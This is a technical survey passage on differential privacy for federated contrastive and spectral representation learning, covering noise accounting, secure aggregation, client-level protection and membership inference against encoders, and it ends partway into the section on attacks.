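Suppose a hospital added enough noise to everything it sends, including encoder weights, to reach ε = 1 for single scans. Even an observer who had every other scan in the dataset could not become much surer whether a particular scan was used, because the hospital's messages would multiply the observer's odds by at most $e^\varepsilon$, or about 2.7, if δ is negligible. *Learning to Generate Image Embeddings with User-level Differential Privacy* (Xu, Collins and colleagues, 2022) describes such a guarantee as plausible deniability about any single example.

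Few federated systems have a guarantee that covers everything they send, and even one that does may protect less than patients expect.

### A noisy matrix next to an unprotected encoder

In FedSC, Jing and colleagues add noise to the correlation matrices but not to the encoder weights. Write $A$ for the noisy matrices that a client sends and $B$ for its encoder updates, and suppose that the pair had a finite ε with δ below 1. Discarding $A$ is post-processing, so $B$ alone would have the same guarantee. But take two neighbouring datasets $D$ and $D'$ that lead to different updates, and let $S$ contain only the update from $D$. The definition would require

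$$1 = \Pr[B(D)\in S] \;\le\; e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[B(D')\in S] + \delta \;=\; e^{\varepsilon}\cdot 0 + \delta$$

which no finite ε can satisfy. The pair therefore has no finite ε, however much noise the client puts into the matrices.

The ordinary composition rule supports the same conclusion but does not prove it. The rule adds up the ε of separate releases, and *Scalable and Private Federated Learning Using Distributed Differential Privacy and Secure Aggregation* (Wei, Nait-Abdesselam and Jammine, 2026) uses it to budget ε over many rounds. Here one of the terms is infinite, so the total is infinite too. Because that total is only an upper limit, the post-processing argument is needed to rule out a finite true value.

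Clients shuffle their records and crop their images at random, but this randomness doesn't restore the guarantee. A finite ε requires the two datasets to produce the same updates with similar probabilities, and ordinary training doesn't ensure that they ever produce the same update. The noise in the matrices doesn't help either. Each client trains against the others' noisy matrices, but the server has those matrices and can treat them as fixed inputs. An attacker who knows 4,999 of a hospital's 5,000 scans and the random seed can test a candidate for the last scan by rerunning the local training and comparing the weights.

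An infinite ε means that the definition sets no limit on leakage, so only attack experiments can show how much the updates actually leak. The ε of the matrices still limits what they add to that leakage. For an attacker who knows all the other records, the matrices multiply the odds already obtained from the updates by at most $e^\varepsilon$. If the updates bring this attacker to even odds, matrices with ε = 1 can raise the probability to at most 73%, and matrices with ε = 3 to at most 95%. FedSC's ε thus describes the privacy loss from adding matrices to federated averaging. To guarantee privacy for the whole system, clients would have to protect the updates too, and the two privacy losses would add up.

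### Several records from one person

To compare a hospital's data with and without a patient who has $k$ scans, one can take out the scans one at a time. Each step multiplies the probability of any output by at most $e^\varepsilon$ and adds δ, so after $k$ steps

$$\Pr[M(D)\in S] \le e^{k\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D')\in S] + \frac{e^{k\varepsilon}-1}{e^{\varepsilon}-1}\,\delta$$

If a patient contributes ten scans, each protected with ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001, the guarantee for the patient as a whole weakens to ε = 10 and δ = 0.13, almost 13,000 times the per-scan δ. This is why Xu and colleagues write that protecting a whole user can be exponentially stronger than protecting single examples.

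Treating the ten scans as one unit with ten times the sensitivity gives a tighter bound for Gaussian noise. With δ still at 0.00001, the accounting formula for repeated releases then gives ε = 11.9 for the patient. Scans of one person tend to have similar representations, which is the worst case for a correlation matrix because their contributions all point the same way. The patient is better protected if ten hospitals of equal size hold one scan each. Each hospital adds independent noise, so the shift that an attacker can detect grows only by a factor of √10, and ε is 3.3.

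In *Subject Membership Inference Attacks in Federated Learning*, Suri, Kanani and colleagues (2022) studied people whose records are held by several organisations. They took handwritten characters from 3,500 people, scattered the images of 1,750 of them over 16 clients and kept the other 1,750 out. Each writer had about 140 images, half of them for training. The attacker ran other images by the same writer through the trained classifier, counted how many had a loss below a threshold, and inferred from a high count that the writer's images were used in training. To set the threshold, the attacker used 100 writers whose membership it already knew, though as few as five were enough for a fairly successful attack.

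Suri and colleagues then repeated the attack on models trained with differential privacy at ε = 4 and δ = 0.00001, varying the unit that the guarantee protected. Random guessing would be right half the time.

| Protected unit | Accuracy of the attack | Accuracy at recognising characters |
|---|---|---|
| None | 82% | 91.9% |
| One record | 73% | 85.1% |
| One person's records | 65% | 81.5% |
| A whole client | 51% | 41.0% |

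With about 70 training images per writer, $k\varepsilon$ is 280, which is so large that it gives effectively no guarantee. Yet noise meant to protect single records removed over a quarter of the attacker's advantage over guessing, so the group bound is very pessimistic here. Protecting all of a person's records as a unit worked better, but lowered accuracy by another 3.6 points. In this method, clients average each person's gradients within a batch before clipping, so that someone with many images counts no more than someone with one.

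How exposed people are also depends on how much they differ from each other. Suri and colleagues tested the attack on a model that predicts the next letter in lines from Shakespeare, treating each speaker as a person. The speakers use letters in much the same way, and the attack did no better than guessing, even without noise.

### Facts about a client as a whole

A hospital may not want the other participants to learn how many of its patients have tuberculosis. Data-level protection does little to prevent this. A hospital with 5,000 scans could publish the number that show the disease, adding Gaussian noise with standard deviation 5. One scan changes the count by at most 1, so the release has ε ≈ 0.98 at δ = 0.00001. Yet everyone learns the share of scans with tuberculosis to within about a tenth of a percentage point.

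The same happens with a correlation matrix, even when the noise is larger than the signal, as in the earlier example of a client with 5,000 records and ε = 3. The noise is spread over 512 × 512 entries, but estimating the share of one class uses only one direction. Suppose that the encoder gives each class its own unit vector, perpendicular to the others. A server can encode its own cat photograph to get the cat vector $u$, then compute $u^\top R u$ from the client's matrix $R$. Without noise, the result is exactly the share of cats. The noise shifts it by σ, which is about 0.0033, or a third of a percentage point. Real encoders separate classes less cleanly, which makes the estimate less precise, but the noise is small enough that the server can still make one.

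An attacker may also learn about a client from the encoder alone. *Black-Box Privacy Attacks on Shared Representations in Multitask Learning* (Abascal, Berrios and colleagues, 2025) tests such attacks on models in which many tasks share one encoder and each task has its own small classifier. Depending on the experiment, a task was a person, a topic or a facial attribute. The attacker sends the encoder a few samples from one task and receives only their representations. It then measures how similar the representations are, or how much their entries vary, and compares the result with a threshold to decide whether the task was used in training. It never sees the classifiers and trains no models for comparison. A strong attacker has samples that were used in training, while a weak one has only new samples from the same person or topic.

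The encoder for celebrity photographs was trained on 256 people, with 22 images each. At a false positive rate of 1%, the strong attacker detected 61.2% of these people from eight images, and the weak attacker detected 2.9% from four. For 128 users of the programming forum Stack Overflow, the strong attacker detected 98.5% and the weak attacker 8.2%. The next table gives accuracies when the attacker labels the higher-scoring half of all tasks as members, so random guessing is 50% accurate.

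| Data | What a task is | Strong attacker | Weak attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Celebrity photographs | One person | 80.0% | 52.4% |
| Handwritten characters | One writer | 61.1% | 53.2% |
| Stack Overflow posts | One user | 98.7% | 58.2% |
| Celebrity photographs | One facial attribute | 68.9% | 52.5% |
| Stack Overflow posts | One topic | 87.0% | 85.9% |

When tasks are people, most of the leakage comes from the training samples themselves, and an attacker without them learns little. But training on a topic teaches the encoder to recognise that topic in any post, so an attacker can use new posts almost as well as the originals.

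Abascal and colleagues explain the difference with a simpler case, in which $T$ tasks each contribute $N$ vectors of dimension $d$ to a published average. The attacker subtracts the population mean from both this average and the average of its own samples, and takes their inner product. The expected result is zero for a task that did not take part. For one that did, it is

$$\frac{d}{T}\Big(\bar\sigma^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{N}\Big)\ \text{with training samples}, \qquad \frac{d}{T}\,\bar\sigma^2\ \text{with fresh ones}$$

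where $\bar\sigma^2$ is the variance between tasks and $\sigma^2$ the variance within a task. The term with $\sigma^2$ comes from the particular records that went into training. The term with $\bar\sigma^2$ stays the same if other records from the same task take their place. Noise that hides one record in $NT$ is up to $N$ times too small to hide a task, which contributes $N$ records that resemble each other.

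None of these encoders had noise added in training, so the experiments don't show how much data-level noise would weaken the attack. They were trained with gradient clipping, but that alone didn't stop the attack. Abascal and colleagues suggest differential privacy for whole users or groups as a defence, but they didn't test it. Their encoders also learned from topic labels, which self-supervised training doesn't use. The attack worked almost as well with fresh posts as with training posts, so this result may not hold for self-supervised encoders.

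Another approach is to hide one sensitive attribute and let everything else through. Liu, Günlü and colleagues (2025), in *Utility–Leakage Trade-Off for Federated Representation Learning*, measure leakage as the mutual information $I(S;Z)$, the amount that a representation $Z$ reveals about an attribute $S$ such as gender. They add Laplace noise to each representation, so that changing the input $X$ changes the probability of any output by a factor of at most $e^\varepsilon$. It follows that

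$$I(S;Z) \le I(X;Z) \le \varepsilon$$

A second decoder learns to rebuild the input from $Z$ and $S$ together. It already receives $S$, so putting $S$ into $Z$ doesn't help it.

On census data split among 20 clients, a classifier guessed gender with 83.9% accuracy from the raw records and 61.4% from the protected representations. About two thirds of the people in this dataset are men, so always guessing "man" would have been more accurate than using the protected representations. Accuracy at predicting income fell only from 85.3% to 83.9%. On criminal-justice records, accuracy fell from 68.8% to 59.8% for guessing race and from 67.8% to 66.9% for predicting reoffending.

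The bound alone doesn't explain these results. An attribute with two values carries at most ln 2, or about 0.69, nats of information, so any ε above 0.69 restricts nothing, and Liu and colleagues list values from 2 to 1,000. The second decoder probably accounts for much of the effect. The method hides one person's gender in that person's representation once the model is in use, but it doesn't hide the share of women in a client's data. Clients also upload their encoder and decoder weights without noise, though Liu and colleagues note that one could combine the method with private training.

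### Who adds the noise

A client that adds its own noise doesn't have to trust the server, but the average is noisier. When $m$ equal clients each add noise of size σ, the average has noise σ/√m. A trusted curator, who receives the exact statistics and adds noise once, needs only σ/m for the same ε, because each client makes up $1/m$ of the average. The ratio between the two is √m, which is about 3 for ten hospitals and 100 for 10,000 phones.

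Secure aggregation can replace the curator because it shows the server only the sum. *Distributed HDMM* (2025), a method for answering statistical queries, uses it this way. In SecAgg, the first practical protocol, every pair of clients agrees on a random mask, which one adds to its vector and the other subtracts. Suppose three clients hold 4, 7 and 5 and keep only the last two digits of every result. The first and second agree on the mask 20, the first and third on 31, and the second and third on 12. The first sends 4 + 20 + 31 = 55. The second computes 7 − 20 + 12 = −1, which wraps around to 99, and the third computes 5 − 31 − 12 = −38, which wraps around to 62. Each message looks random by itself, but they sum to 216, whose last two digits are 16, the true total.

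The overhead comes from setting up and repairing the masks. In SecAgg, every client exchanges keys with every other, so the number of messages grows with the square of the number of clients (Mehmood, Tatsis and colleagues, 2026). If a client drops out, the others have to help remove its masks. SecAgg+ pairs each client with only a few others. *DisAgg* instead has a small committee of clients do the adding. Every client splits its update into random-looking shares, one for each committee member, and the server reconstructs the total from the members' partial sums. With 100,000 clients and vectors of 100,000 entries, this was 4.6 times as fast as the best earlier protocol. A symmetric matrix for 512-dimensional representations has about 131,000 distinct entries, so sharing it securely is a task of roughly the same size as that test. Encoders can be far larger. FedSC would also need a change,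 because its server reuses each absent client's last matrix, which it could not recover from a sum.

Secure aggregation hides the separate messages but not what their sum reveals. The sum is exact, so without noise secure aggregation has no finite ε either. Suri and colleagues found that a jointly trained model exposed writers more than models trained by single clients did, and that federated training exposed them about as much as pooling the data.

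With secure aggregation, ten hospitals can match the curator's accuracy if each adds 32% (1/√10) of the noise it would need alone, but each then relies on the others to add their shares. Boenisch (2025), in *A self-portrayal of GI Junior Fellow Franziska Boenisch*, points out that users cannot check whether the others do so, and that a dishonest server could add its own devices that leave out the noise. If nine of the ten hospitals work with the server and leave out their noise, only the tenth hospital's share protects its data, and ε rises from 1 to 3.3. If only one phone among 1,000 is honest, ε rises from 1 to 52. The accuracy gained from sharing the noise therefore grows with the size of the federation, as does the protection lost if the sharing fails.

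Wei and colleagues avoid this risk by having each client add its full noise before a secure sum. The client splits its noisy gradient among three intermediate servers, and an attacker would have to compromise all of them to see it. Summing is post-processing, so the method gives the same guarantee as client-side noise alone, with no reduction in noise. Uploads triple, and a round takes 10 seconds instead of 8.4. The only test was a regression with three parameters and at most six clients. Their method fitted the data slightly better than client-side noise alone (R² of 0.967 against 0.936), but the difference is probably chance, since both add the same noise. Wei and colleagues set ε to 0.1 per round, which their composition formula turns into a total of about 28 over the 1,218 rounds of training. The guarantee covers single records, because clients clip the gradient of each record, although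 Wei and colleagues describe it as client-level.

### Noise for a whole client

Client-level protection clips each client's entire update to a fixed length and adds noise in proportion to that length. The protection then doesn't depend on how many photographs a person has, and it hides the client's mix of classes as well as it hides any single record. The client can also train for any number of local steps, with any loss, because the clipping and noise apply only to the finished update.

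CENTAUR, the method in *Share Your Representation Only* (Shen, Hassani and colleagues, 2023), needs less of this noise. Each client keeps its own classifier and sends only the change in the encoder. The server clips and averages these changes, then adds noise. Clients with different classes differ mostly in the classifiers they need. If they share the whole network, their updates stay large even at the best shared solution, and clipping distorts them. If they share only the encoder, the updates shrink during training, so a small clipping length with correspondingly little noise is enough.

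With 1,000 clients holding two CIFAR-10 classes each, CENTAUR reached 76.2% accuracy at ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001, while private averaging of the whole network reached 57.0%. Clients that trained alone, without noise, reached 74.1%. Training alone is a demanding comparison because the clients share nothing. CENTAUR was the only private method to beat it in all six settings, by 0.7 to 5.3 points. The guarantee requires either a trusted server or a cryptographic substitute. The networks were small and were trained with labels. Shen and colleagues also left out data augmentation because it lowered accuracy under noise, but contrastive learning needs augmentation to produce its two views.

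Xu and colleagues tried client-level noise on a much larger encoder, with 23.8 million weights, that turns photographs of faces into vectors. Their method, DP-FedEmb, randomly puts users into groups of 32 and trains a copy of the encoder on each group, along with a temporary classifier. It clips each group's change to the encoder and adds noise to the sum. It discards the classifiers because a shared one for ten million people would have 1.28 billion weights, all needing noise. Self-supervised training has no such classifier, so it gains nothing from discarding one. Random grouping also requires everyone's photographs to be in one data centre, so users must trust the operator with their raw data.

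DP-FedEmb recognised 72.6% of matching faces at a false acceptance rate of one in a thousand, compared with 75.6% for ordinary central training. Xu and colleagues report a privacy guarantee of ε = 3.9 at δ = 10⁻⁷, but for a different set-up from the one in which they measured accuracy. They measured accuracy with 9,047 people, 2,048 users per round and very little noise, and calculated ε for ten million people, with 64 times as many users per round and 64 times the noise multiplier. They argue that accuracy would not fall in the larger set-up because the signal would grow as fast as the noise, and they cite earlier work in which this held. They had also pretrained the encoder on public images, which raised accuracy by more than five points at the same noise level in tests on a smaller network.

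Client-level protection of correlation matrices is realistic for large numbers of phones, but not for a handful of hospitals. A client among $m$ of equal weight contributes as much to the average as a single record among $m$ would, so it needs the same noise. If 100,000 phones share the noise under secure aggregation, client-level protection at ε = 1 and δ = 0.000001 over 200 rounds adds noise of norm 0.39 to the average matrix, whose own norm is at most 1. For ten hospitals, the same protection would add noise of norm 3,900.

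## Why contrastive encoder updates need so much noise

A hospital that wants data-level protection for everything it sends must protect its encoder updates as well as its correlation matrices. The standard method is DP-SGD, a private form of gradient training that Abadi and colleagues described in 2016. It limits how much each record can contribute to a training step and adds enough noise to hide that contribution. This works when the loss is decomposable, meaning it is a sum of terms that each depend on only one record. A contrastive loss is not decomposable, so the same protection requires far more noise.

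### A private step on a decomposable loss

At each step the client draws a random batch of about $B$ records and computes a separate gradient $g_i$ for each. It scales any gradient longer than a fixed length $C$ down to $C$, adds up the results, adds noise and updates the weights:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{B}\mathrm{clip}_C(g_i) + \nu C\,\xi\Big)$$

Here ξ has an independent standard normal entry for every weight. The noise multiplier ν is the standard deviation of the noise divided by the sensitivity, which in this case is $C$.

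The sensitivity is $C$ because, with a decomposable loss, $g_i$ depends only on record $i$ and the current weights. If the client adds one scan to the batch, the sum gains one vector of length at most $C$ and every other term stays the same. (Replacing a scan can move the sum by $2C$.) The bound doesn't depend on batch size, so a larger batch adds signal without adding noise. The weights after the step and the update that the client eventually sends are both post-processing of the noisy sum.

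### One record in every denominator

In InfoNCE, every record serves as a negative for all the others. A new scan in the batch adds a term to the denominator of every other scan's loss and so can change all $B$ existing gradients. Write $g_i$ for the gradients before the addition and $g_i'$ for those after it. By the triangle inequality,

$$\Big\|\sum_{i=1}^{B+1}\mathrm{clip}_C(g_i') - \sum_{i=1}^{B}\mathrm{clip}_C(g_i)\Big\| \;\le\; \underbrace{\|\mathrm{clip}_C(g_{B+1}')\|}_{\le\, C} + \sum_{i=1}^{B}\underbrace{\|\mathrm{clip}_C(g_i')-\mathrm{clip}_C(g_i)\|}_{\le\, 2C} \;\le\; (2B+1)\,C$$

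Each existing term can change by up to $2C$ because a clipped gradient of length $C$ can reverse direction. For a batch of 2,048, the bound is $4{,}097\,C$.

*Differentially Private Contrastive Learning via Bounding Group-level Contribution* (Li, Gong and colleagues, 2026) uses batches of this size on CIFAR-10, with a noise multiplier of 1.14 for ε = 10. If a client scaled that noise to the bound of $4{,}097\,C$, it would add noise of about $4{,}700\,C$ to every weight, while the entire sum of 2,048 clipped gradients has length at most $2{,}048\,C$.

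Ordinary records will be far from this worst case. At τ = 0.5, one new record makes up at most 2.6% of any denominator in a batch of 2,048, and typically about 0.05%. But the gradient of a similarity with respect to the weights has no fixed maximum, so even a small share of it can reverse another record's gradient. Clipping doesn't prevent this, because it limits the length of each gradient but not how much its direction can change.

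Kong, Muñoz Medina and Ribero (2025), in *Differentially Private Optimization for Non-Decomposable Objective Functions*, clip the gradients of the pairwise similarities individually before combining them. This keeps the sensitivity below 17 times the clipping length, however large the batch. The bound is for a temperature of 1 and rises steeply at lower temperatures, where one close negative can dominate a denominator in the loss.

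### Clipping the batch as a whole

A client can also add up the raw gradients first and clip the total once. However changing one record affects the individual gradients, the clipped total has length at most $C$ before and after the change, so it changes by at most $2C$, regardless of batch size.

The cap of $C$ now applies to the whole signal, though. A larger batch may give a more accurate direction, but it can't make the signal any longer relative to the noise. For a batch of 2,048:

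| Loss and clipping | Sensitivity | Longest possible signal | Signal divided by sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decomposable, each record clipped | $C$ | $2{,}048\,C$ | 2,048 |
| InfoNCE, each record clipped | $4{,}097\,C$ | $2{,}048\,C$ | 0.5 |
| InfoNCE, whole batch clipped | $2C$ | $C$ | 0.5 |

At best, the two ways of clipping InfoNCE gradients do equally well, and both fall short of a decomposable loss by a factor of about 4,100. Whole-batch clipping works better in practice because a long total gradient always reaches the cap on its length, whereas separately clipped gradients partly cancel when added. When Kong and colleagues tried whole-batch clipping on CIFAR-10, it barely lowered the training loss at any batch size or clipping length they tested. Li and colleagues raise the cap by splitting the batch into groups, contrasting records only within each group, and clipping each group's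 gradient once.

### Which losses couple records

Several self-supervised losses, including InfoNCE, have this problem. *Barlow Twins* (2021) uses no explicit negatives, but each record's gradient still depends on all the others in the batch, because the loss centres the representations on their batch average and computes a correlation matrix between two sets of views over the batch. It pushes this matrix towards the identity so that different entries of the representation carry different information. The spectral loss has the same problem because it squares the entries of a matrix averaged over records.

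*Momentum Contrast for Unsupervised Visual Representation Learning* (2019) introduced MoCo, which takes each batch's negatives from a queue of representations from earlier batches. A record therefore keeps affecting other records' gradients after its own step. With a queue of 4,096 entries and batches of 512, this lasts for eight more steps. The usual privacy accounting assumes that past records affect a step only through the noisy weights, which is false when the queue holds representations without added noise.

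Batch normalisation, a common network layer, rescales each unit by its average and spread over the batch, so the representation of one scan depends on the other scans in the batch, whatever the loss. *Momentum Contrast for Unsupervised Visual Representation Learning* suggests that a network can use this dependence to do well at the training task without learning useful representations, and it shuffles records between processors to prevent that. Shuffling doesn't help with privacy, because each record is still normalised together with other records.

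Masked reconstruction avoids these problems. A masked autoencoder hides part of an image and learns to fill it in, and its loss for each image is the squared error on that image alone. This is why Yu, Sanjabi and colleagues (2023) chose it for private training in *ViP*. In federated learning, the loss also has no between-client term for plain averaging to drop, so clients don't need to share matrices.

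Predictor methods such as BYOL compare two views of one record, so only batch normalisation couples their records. *BYOL works even without batch statistics* (2020) showed that BYOL doesn't depend on this coupling, as some researchers had suspected when they proposed that batch averages acted as hidden negatives. Accuracy was 65.7% with the normalisation layers removed and the initial weights adjusted, and 73.9% with a replacement that doesn't use the batch. BYOL's slowly changing copy of the network needs no extra noise, since the client computes it from past weights that are already noisy. However, Yu and colleagues found that this copy can make training unstable, which they expect to be a problem under noise.

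| Training method | What one record's gradient depends on, besides the weights | Decomposable |
|---|---|---|
| InfoNCE with negatives from the batch | Every record in the batch | No |
| Barlow Twins | Batch averages and the batch's correlation matrix | No |
| Spectral loss | The batch's correlation matrix | No |
| MoCo | Records from earlier batches | No |
| Any loss with batch normalisation | Batch averages and spreads | No |
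| Masked autoencoder | That record only | Yes |
| BYOL without batch normalisation | That record only | Yes |

Switching to a decomposable loss can reduce accuracy even without added noise. Jing and colleagues ran plain federated averaging with both BYOL and the spectral loss on data split by class. On CIFAR-10, BYOL reached 68.1% and the spectral loss reached 77.8%. On CIFAR-100, BYOL reached 43.5% and the spectral loss reached 56.2%. The gap was less than three points on SVHN, where clients hold more images.

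### Ten thousand noisy steps

Even with a decomposable loss, DP-SGD suits federated clients poorly because they take many noisy steps. A hospital with 5,000 scans that used the settings from Jing and colleagues' CIFAR-10 runs would train for 200 rounds, with five local epochs per round and batches of 512. Each epoch has about ten batches, so the hospital would take about 10,000 noisy steps. If it shared correlation matrices instead, it would release at most one per round, or 200 in total.

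*Deep Learning with Gaussian Differential Privacy* (2019) gives a short formula for the total cost of $T$ steps. It measures the cost by κ, the number of standard deviations between the two normal distributions that a membership attacker has to tell apart:

$$\kappa \approx \frac{B}{n}\sqrt{T\,\big(e^{1/\nu^2}-1\big)}$$

A guarantee of ε = 3 at δ = 0.00001 corresponds to κ ≈ 0.72. With $B$ = 512, $n$ = 5,000 and $T$ = 10,000, the hospital needs ν ≈ 14. The formula is an approximation for a large number of steps. The more common Rényi accountant, which is based on *Rényi Differential Privacy of the Sampled Gaussian Mechanism* (2019), gives about 15.

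Releasing 200 matrices at the same ε and δ takes a multiplier of about 20, which is higher than the multiplier for 10,000 gradient steps, so comparing the two counts exaggerates the difference. Each gradient step uses about a tenth of the scans, and the attacker doesn't know which, so one step causes much less privacy loss than one matrix. This holds only if the batches are truly random. If the hospital went through its scans in an order the attacker knew, each scan would count 1,000 times, once per epoch, and ν would have to be 44.

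Longer training still requires more noise. With a tenth as many epochs, ν would drop from 14 to 4.6. Yu and colleagues note that self-supervised training needs many more epochs than supervised training, and they shorten the private phase by first training on computer-generated images.

### Noise in every weight

The client adds noise to each weight independently. With $d$ weights, the noise vector has length about $\nu C\sqrt d$, while clipping limits the signal's length to $BC$ regardless of $d$. ResNet18, a common image encoder, has about 11 million weights, so at $\nu = 14.2$ the noise has length about $47{,}000\,C$, which is 92 times the longest possible signal from 512 scans. For a standard ResNet20, with about 270,000 weights, the ratio is 14 at the same noise level and batch size.

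The next table gives the ratio for a single step with ResNet18 at ε = 3 and δ = 0.00001. The phone trains on all its photographs at every step, also for 1,000 epochs.

| Client and loss | Noise multiplier | Longest signal | Length of noise | Noise divided by signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital, 5,000 scans, decomposable | 14 | $512\,C$ | $47{,}000\,C$ | 92 |
| Hospital, InfoNCE, each record clipped | 14 | $512\,C$ | 48 million $C$ | 95,000 |
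| Hospital, InfoNCE, whole batch clipped | 14 | $C$ | $94{,}000\,C$ | 94,000 |
| Phone, 100 photographs, decomposable | 44 | $100\,C$ | $146{,}000\,C$ | 1,500 |

A ratio of 92 falls over a round because noise partly cancels from step to step while a steady signal adds up. If all the gradients point the same way, the ratio drops to 13 over the round's 50 steps and to about 4 after averaging ten hospitals. They don't, so the real ratio is higher. The same averaging would leave InfoNCE with a ratio of about 4,200. A noisy correlation matrix with the same guarantee has a ratio of 2.8 for one hospital and 0.9 for ten, using the sensitivity for replacement and representations clipped to length one. The number of weights therefore makes an encoder update several times noisier than a matrix, and the coupling of records multiplies the ratio by about another thousand.

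Smaller datasets need more noise because one record is a larger part of each batch. The phone's ratio is 16 times the hospital's. Yu and colleagues varied the size of a training set while holding ε and the batch size fixed. Smaller sets required more noise, and at high noise levels the training loss stopped falling after a certain number of steps.

Supervised training has a decomposable loss, so it gives some idea of how much accuracy private training loses even without coupling between examples. *Evaluating Differential Privacy Against Membership Inference in Federated Learning* (2026) trained a classifier on genomic data split among clients. The classifier reached about 93% accuracy without noise. At ε = 200, a nearly meaningless guarantee, accuracy was 83% to 85% with one or five local epochs per round and 79.8% with twenty. At ε = 10, the classifier was close to useless. The paper attributes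 the lower accuracy at twenty epochs to clipping, but more epochs also mean more noisy steps, which need more noise for the same ε.

Processing the gradient after noise is added can recover some of the signal without weakening the privacy guarantee. *Spectral Gradient Orthogonalization Improves Differentially Private Training at Scale* (2026) treats the noisy gradient as a matrix and replaces it with a nearby orthogonal one. With batches of 4,096 at ε = 4, this improved accuracy by 20.9% over plain DP-SGD. It made training worse when the signal-to-noise ratio, which depends on the batch size and the noise multiplier, fell below a threshold. A hospital with 5,000 scans can hardly form batches of 4,096, so its ratio may well be below that threshold.

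### Clipping the finished update

Client-level methods avoid the coupling problem because they clip only the finished update, to length at most $S$. This is whole-batch clipping on a larger scale. One scan may have influenced every step of local training, so we have to assume that changing it could replace the update with any other vector of length at most $S$. The sensitivity is therefore $2S$, the same as for replacing all 5,000 scans, and the hospital gets client-level protection even if it only needs to protect individual scans.

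The client also needs as much noise as client-level protection requires. If it adds its own noise, running 200 rounds at ε = 3 and δ = 0.00001 requires a noise vector 130,000 times as long as the signal in each update. With a decomposable loss and data-level protection, that ratio was 13 per round. The ratio is 10,000 times larger here, or twice the number of scans, because under client-level protection individual records are no longer hidden by being part of a large dataset.

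*DP-BREM* (2023) and *On Privacy and Personalization in Cross-Silo Federated Learning* (2022) both use data-level protection for organisations. The 2022 paper also lets each organisation set its own ε, since those in different jurisdictions may need different values.

### Making the spectral loss decomposable

Unlike InfoNCE, the spectral loss offers a way to avoid the coupling between records. In FedSC's loss for client $j$, the contraction term and the between-client term, $(1-q_j)\,\mathrm{Tr}(R_j\bar R_{-j})$, are both averages over the client's records. This holds for the between-client term because the other clients' matrix $\bar R_{-j}$ stays fixed during local training and the trace is the average of $z^\top\bar R_{-j}\,z$ over those records. Only the within-client term, $\tfrac{q_j}{2}\|R_j\|_F^2$, compares the client's records with each other.

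Now let the client treat its own matrix as it already treats everyone else's. At the start of the round it has sent the server a noisy copy $\tilde R_j$. Replace $\tfrac12\|R_j\|_F^2$ with $\mathrm{Tr}(R_j\tilde R_j)$ and hold $\tilde R_j$ fixed. The ½ disappears for the same reason as in the between-client term, so that the gradients match when the copy is exact. The two contrast terms then combine:

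$$q_j\,\mathrm{Tr}(R_j\tilde R_j) + (1-q_j)\,\mathrm{Tr}(R_j\bar R_{-j}) = \mathrm{Tr}(R_j\tilde R), \qquad \tilde R = \sum_i q_i\tilde R_i$$

The matrix $\tilde R$ is the noisy sum that the server sends back anyway. The local loss becomes

$$\tilde L_j(\theta) = \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell(x_i), \qquad \ell(x) = \mathbb E\big[-z(x)^\top z(x^+) + z(x)^\top\tilde R\,z(x)\big]$$

with the expectation over random views of the record. Each $\ell(x_i)$ depends on one record, the weights and a matrix that the client has already released. One record therefore moves the clipped sum by at most $C$, and ordinary DP-SGD applies, provided that the encoder has no batch normalisation.

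The client has to use the noisy matrix as the fixed copy. If it used its exact matrix, changing one scan would change that matrix and, through it, the gradient of every other scan.

The guarantee covers both the matrices and the encoder updates, and their privacy losses combine as $\kappa^2 = \kappa_{\text{matrix}}^2 + \kappa_{\text{encoder}}^2$. A hospital that allocates a fifth of $\kappa^2$ to the matrices needs 12% more noise in its gradients than if it allocated everything to the gradients, and 2.2 times as much noise in its matrices as if it allocated everything to the matrices. Batch gradients are also unbiased before clipping, whereas in FedSC they are biased because the square of a batch average is on average larger than the square of the full average.

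The main new problem is that the matrix becomes out of date as the encoder changes. In the example of 100 cats and 100 cars, suppose that the encoder gives all cats one unit vector and all cars a perpendicular one, so that the pooled loss is −0.75. Without noise, $\tilde R$ penalises each of these two directions by 0.5 and every other direction by nothing. Each photograph's own loss is −0.5, and it drops to −1 if the photograph's representation moves to an unused third direction. If all 200 move to the same one, the fixed-matrix loss falls to −1, but the pooled loss rises to −0.5. The next matrix would penalise that direction, and the representations might then all move to another. With noise, they would tend to move in whichever direction the noise happens to favour. The client must also fix or limit the length of its representations, since otherwise it could lower the loss indefinitely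 by stretching them along an unpenalised direction.

Small learning rates and short local training would reduce this problem. In FedSC's convergence analysis, the error from an outdated matrix shrinks with the square of the learning rate. Clients could also refresh the matrix after every epoch instead of every round, but they would then release it 1,000 times instead of 200, and each release would need 2.2 times as much noise.

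The fixed matrix removes the factor of about a thousand that comes from coupling, but it does not reduce the other problem, the noise in every weight. The hospital still has a ratio of roughly 100 per step, including the effect of using part of the budget on matrices.

The argument above is a derivation, and no published experiment seems to have tested it. Kong and colleagues describe two related methods. DPCL (2022) adds noise to the similarities between pairs of records and computes the loss from the noisy values, but its proof assumes a limit on each gradient's sensitivity, which Li and colleagues consider hard to guarantee for deep encoders. In a federated method by Wu and colleagues (2022), the server makes negatives from noisy representations sent by users. A first test of the fixed matrix would take few resources. Running FedSC with this matrix and no noise would show how much the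 stale matrix lowers accuracy, an effect that noise in the weights would otherwise obscure.

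## Membership inference and memorisation in encoders

When clients send encoder weights without noise, the only way to measure how much the weights leak is to attack them. Most published attacks are membership inference attacks, which need only the finished encoder. Nearly all the experiments use encoders trained on pooled data, so it is uncertain how well the results apply to encoders averaged across clients.

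### Comparing views of one record

Over 1,000 passes through a hospital's scans, contrastive training pulls the representations of two views of each scan together 1,000 times. The encoder generalises imperfectly to new scans, so the representations of two views of a new scan are usually further apart. To test whether an image was in the training set, an attacker can crop and recolour it, encode the resulting views and measure how similar their representations are. The attack doesn't require labels or access to the encoder's weights.

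The similarity between a single pair of views is an unreliable sign of membership, because two random crops may overlap almost completely or not at all. *EncoderMI* (Liu, Qu and colleagues, 2021) uses ten views of each image and trains a small network on the sorted similarities of the 45 pairs. The attacker gets the training data for this network from its own encoder, called a shadow encoder, which it trains on images it has chosen, so it knows which images are members. It then applies the network to similarities from the target encoder.

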